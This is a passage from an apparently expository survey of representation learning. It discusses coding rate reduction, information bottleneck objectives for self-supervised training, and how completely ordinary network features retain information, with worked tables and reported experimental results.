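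ΔR = R(Z) − Σ (N_k/N) R(Z_k)

The first term rewards features that spread out overall, and the second penalizes spread within each class. The features must have a fixed scale, because otherwise a network could increase ΔR by making them larger.

Consider two equally common classes with feature vectors of four numbers and length 1, and let ε² = 0.5. Four arrangements give these values:

| Arrangement | Overall rate | Average rate within classes | ΔR |
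|---|---|---|---|
| All examples at one point | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Each class at its own point, at right angles | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0.74 |
| Each class spread evenly over its own plane, at right angles | 3.17 | 2.32 | 0.85 |
| Both classes spread evenly over all four directions | 3.17 | 3.17 | 0 |

The second arrangement scores best under the information bottleneck, because its points hold the full bit about the label and nothing else. The third scores best under coding rate reduction, because spreading each class over a plane increases the overall rate by 0.85 bits and the rate within classes by only 0.74, a net gain of 0.11 bits.

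Yu and colleagues prove that this holds in general for the best possible features. If there are enough dimensions and ε is small enough, the classes occupy spaces at right angles to one another, and each class uses as many dimensions as it is allowed. Buchanan and colleagues describe a later result for a version of the objective that penalizes large features. If the penalty is kept within a limit, every local maximum has classes at right angles, and gradient methods started at random almost always reach a local maximum. Both results treat the features as numbers that can be adjusted freely, but a network can change its features only by changing weights that all examples share.

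A high ΔR doesn't ensure that features are complete for the input. ΔR depends only on how the features spread, so a network could fill a class's plane with one kind of detail and drop the rest. That completeness depends on the decoder that Buchanan and colleagues also require.

### Evidence for coding rate reduction

In experiments with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the features of each class occupied about 10 to 12 dimensions, far more than after training with the usual classification loss. Images along the same direction within a class looked alike, which suggests that the features kept distinctions between kinds of birds or ships. The accuracy for different shares of randomly corrupted training labels was:

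| Corrupted labels | Usual loss | Coding rate reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 91.2% |
| 30% | 79.2% | 88.2% |
| 50% | 60.4% | 84.3% |

The richer features neither helped nor hurt when the labels were correct, but they had a large advantage when many labels were wrong. Yu and colleagues say the reason is still unknown. They used the same training settings for both losses, but only coding rate reduction used a final classifier that chose the class with the nearest subspace. The comparison therefore does not show that variety within classes caused the gain.

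The principle also works without class labels if training treats the altered copies of each image, such as crops, as one class. On CIFAR-10, maximizing ΔR directly gave features whose clusters matched the true classes for 57.0% of images. Yu and colleagues had to rescale the overall rate to reach 68.4%, compared with 62.3% for the best earlier method they list. SimDINO, a variant that needs less computation, replaces the rate within classes with the similarity between copies of an image. Buchanan and colleagues report that a linear classifier on its features reached 77.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.3% for the established method DINO. Because SimDINO changes part of the formula, this result supports the general approach more than the exact formula.

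In *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) question whether the objective explains why such networks work. They study sparse rate reduction, a variant of the objective that led to CRATE, a network whose layers are meant to act as successive steps of the optimization. They point out that earlier work had not established whether CRATE optimizes this variant in practice, or whether doing so causes good generalization. They used it to predict generalization across many versions of the network, and found that adding it to the training loss improved image classification. This shows that the variant can be useful, but not that networks trained without it succeed because they optimize it.

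### When there is no label

Many current models first learn from data without labels, which is called self-supervised training. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, review what could then take the label's place in the bottleneck. A common answer uses two views of the same thing, X₁ and X₂, such as two altered copies of a photograph. It assumes that either view alone contains nearly everything a later task requires:

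I(Y;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε and I(Y;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε

where ε is small. Under this assumption, the features T₁ of the first view should keep what they reveal about the second, I(X₂;T₁), and drop the rest, I(X₁;T₁|X₂). If the views share only the label, this reduces to the ordinary bottleneck. If they are identical, there is nothing to drop.

The choice of views therefore decides what counts as surplus. If the alterations to the sixteen photographs change the lighting so much that day can't be told from night, the views still share the class but not the time of day, so the time of day counts as surplus.

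Most self-supervised methods have no explicit penalty on I(X;T), but Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun argue that they compress anyway. These methods make the features of one view of an input predictable from those of another, and simpler features are easier to predict. A separate part of the training has to stop the features from becoming constant.

Compression does harm when the assumption fails. For example, a video and its soundtrack may share enough information to identify an object but not enough to track its position. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun conclude that the objective should then increase I(X;T), whereas the bottleneck objective reduces it. They cite Wang and colleagues, who did this with three self-supervised methods and improved classification, object detection and segmentation. They also expect the assumption to become less suitable as single models serve more tasks, because any two views are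 unlikely to share all the information that every task needs.

### How complete ordinary features are

Ordinary features keep information useful for more than predicting their training label, but they don't serve every other purpose equally well. The clearest comparisons start from one pretrained network and train it further. Training wide features to predict families preserved nearly all their accuracy for species, while training on a single domain made inputs from other domains much harder to detect by nearest-neighbor distance. Accuracy at predicting unneeded details fell to chance only in a narrow layer on an artificial task.

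These losses were measured by what a particular probe or detector could use, so they do not show that the information was gone. Strict minimality is therefore a poor description of the features that ordinary training produces. Someone who plans to reuse a network needs to know whether its features hold the required detail in a form that the next classifier can use.
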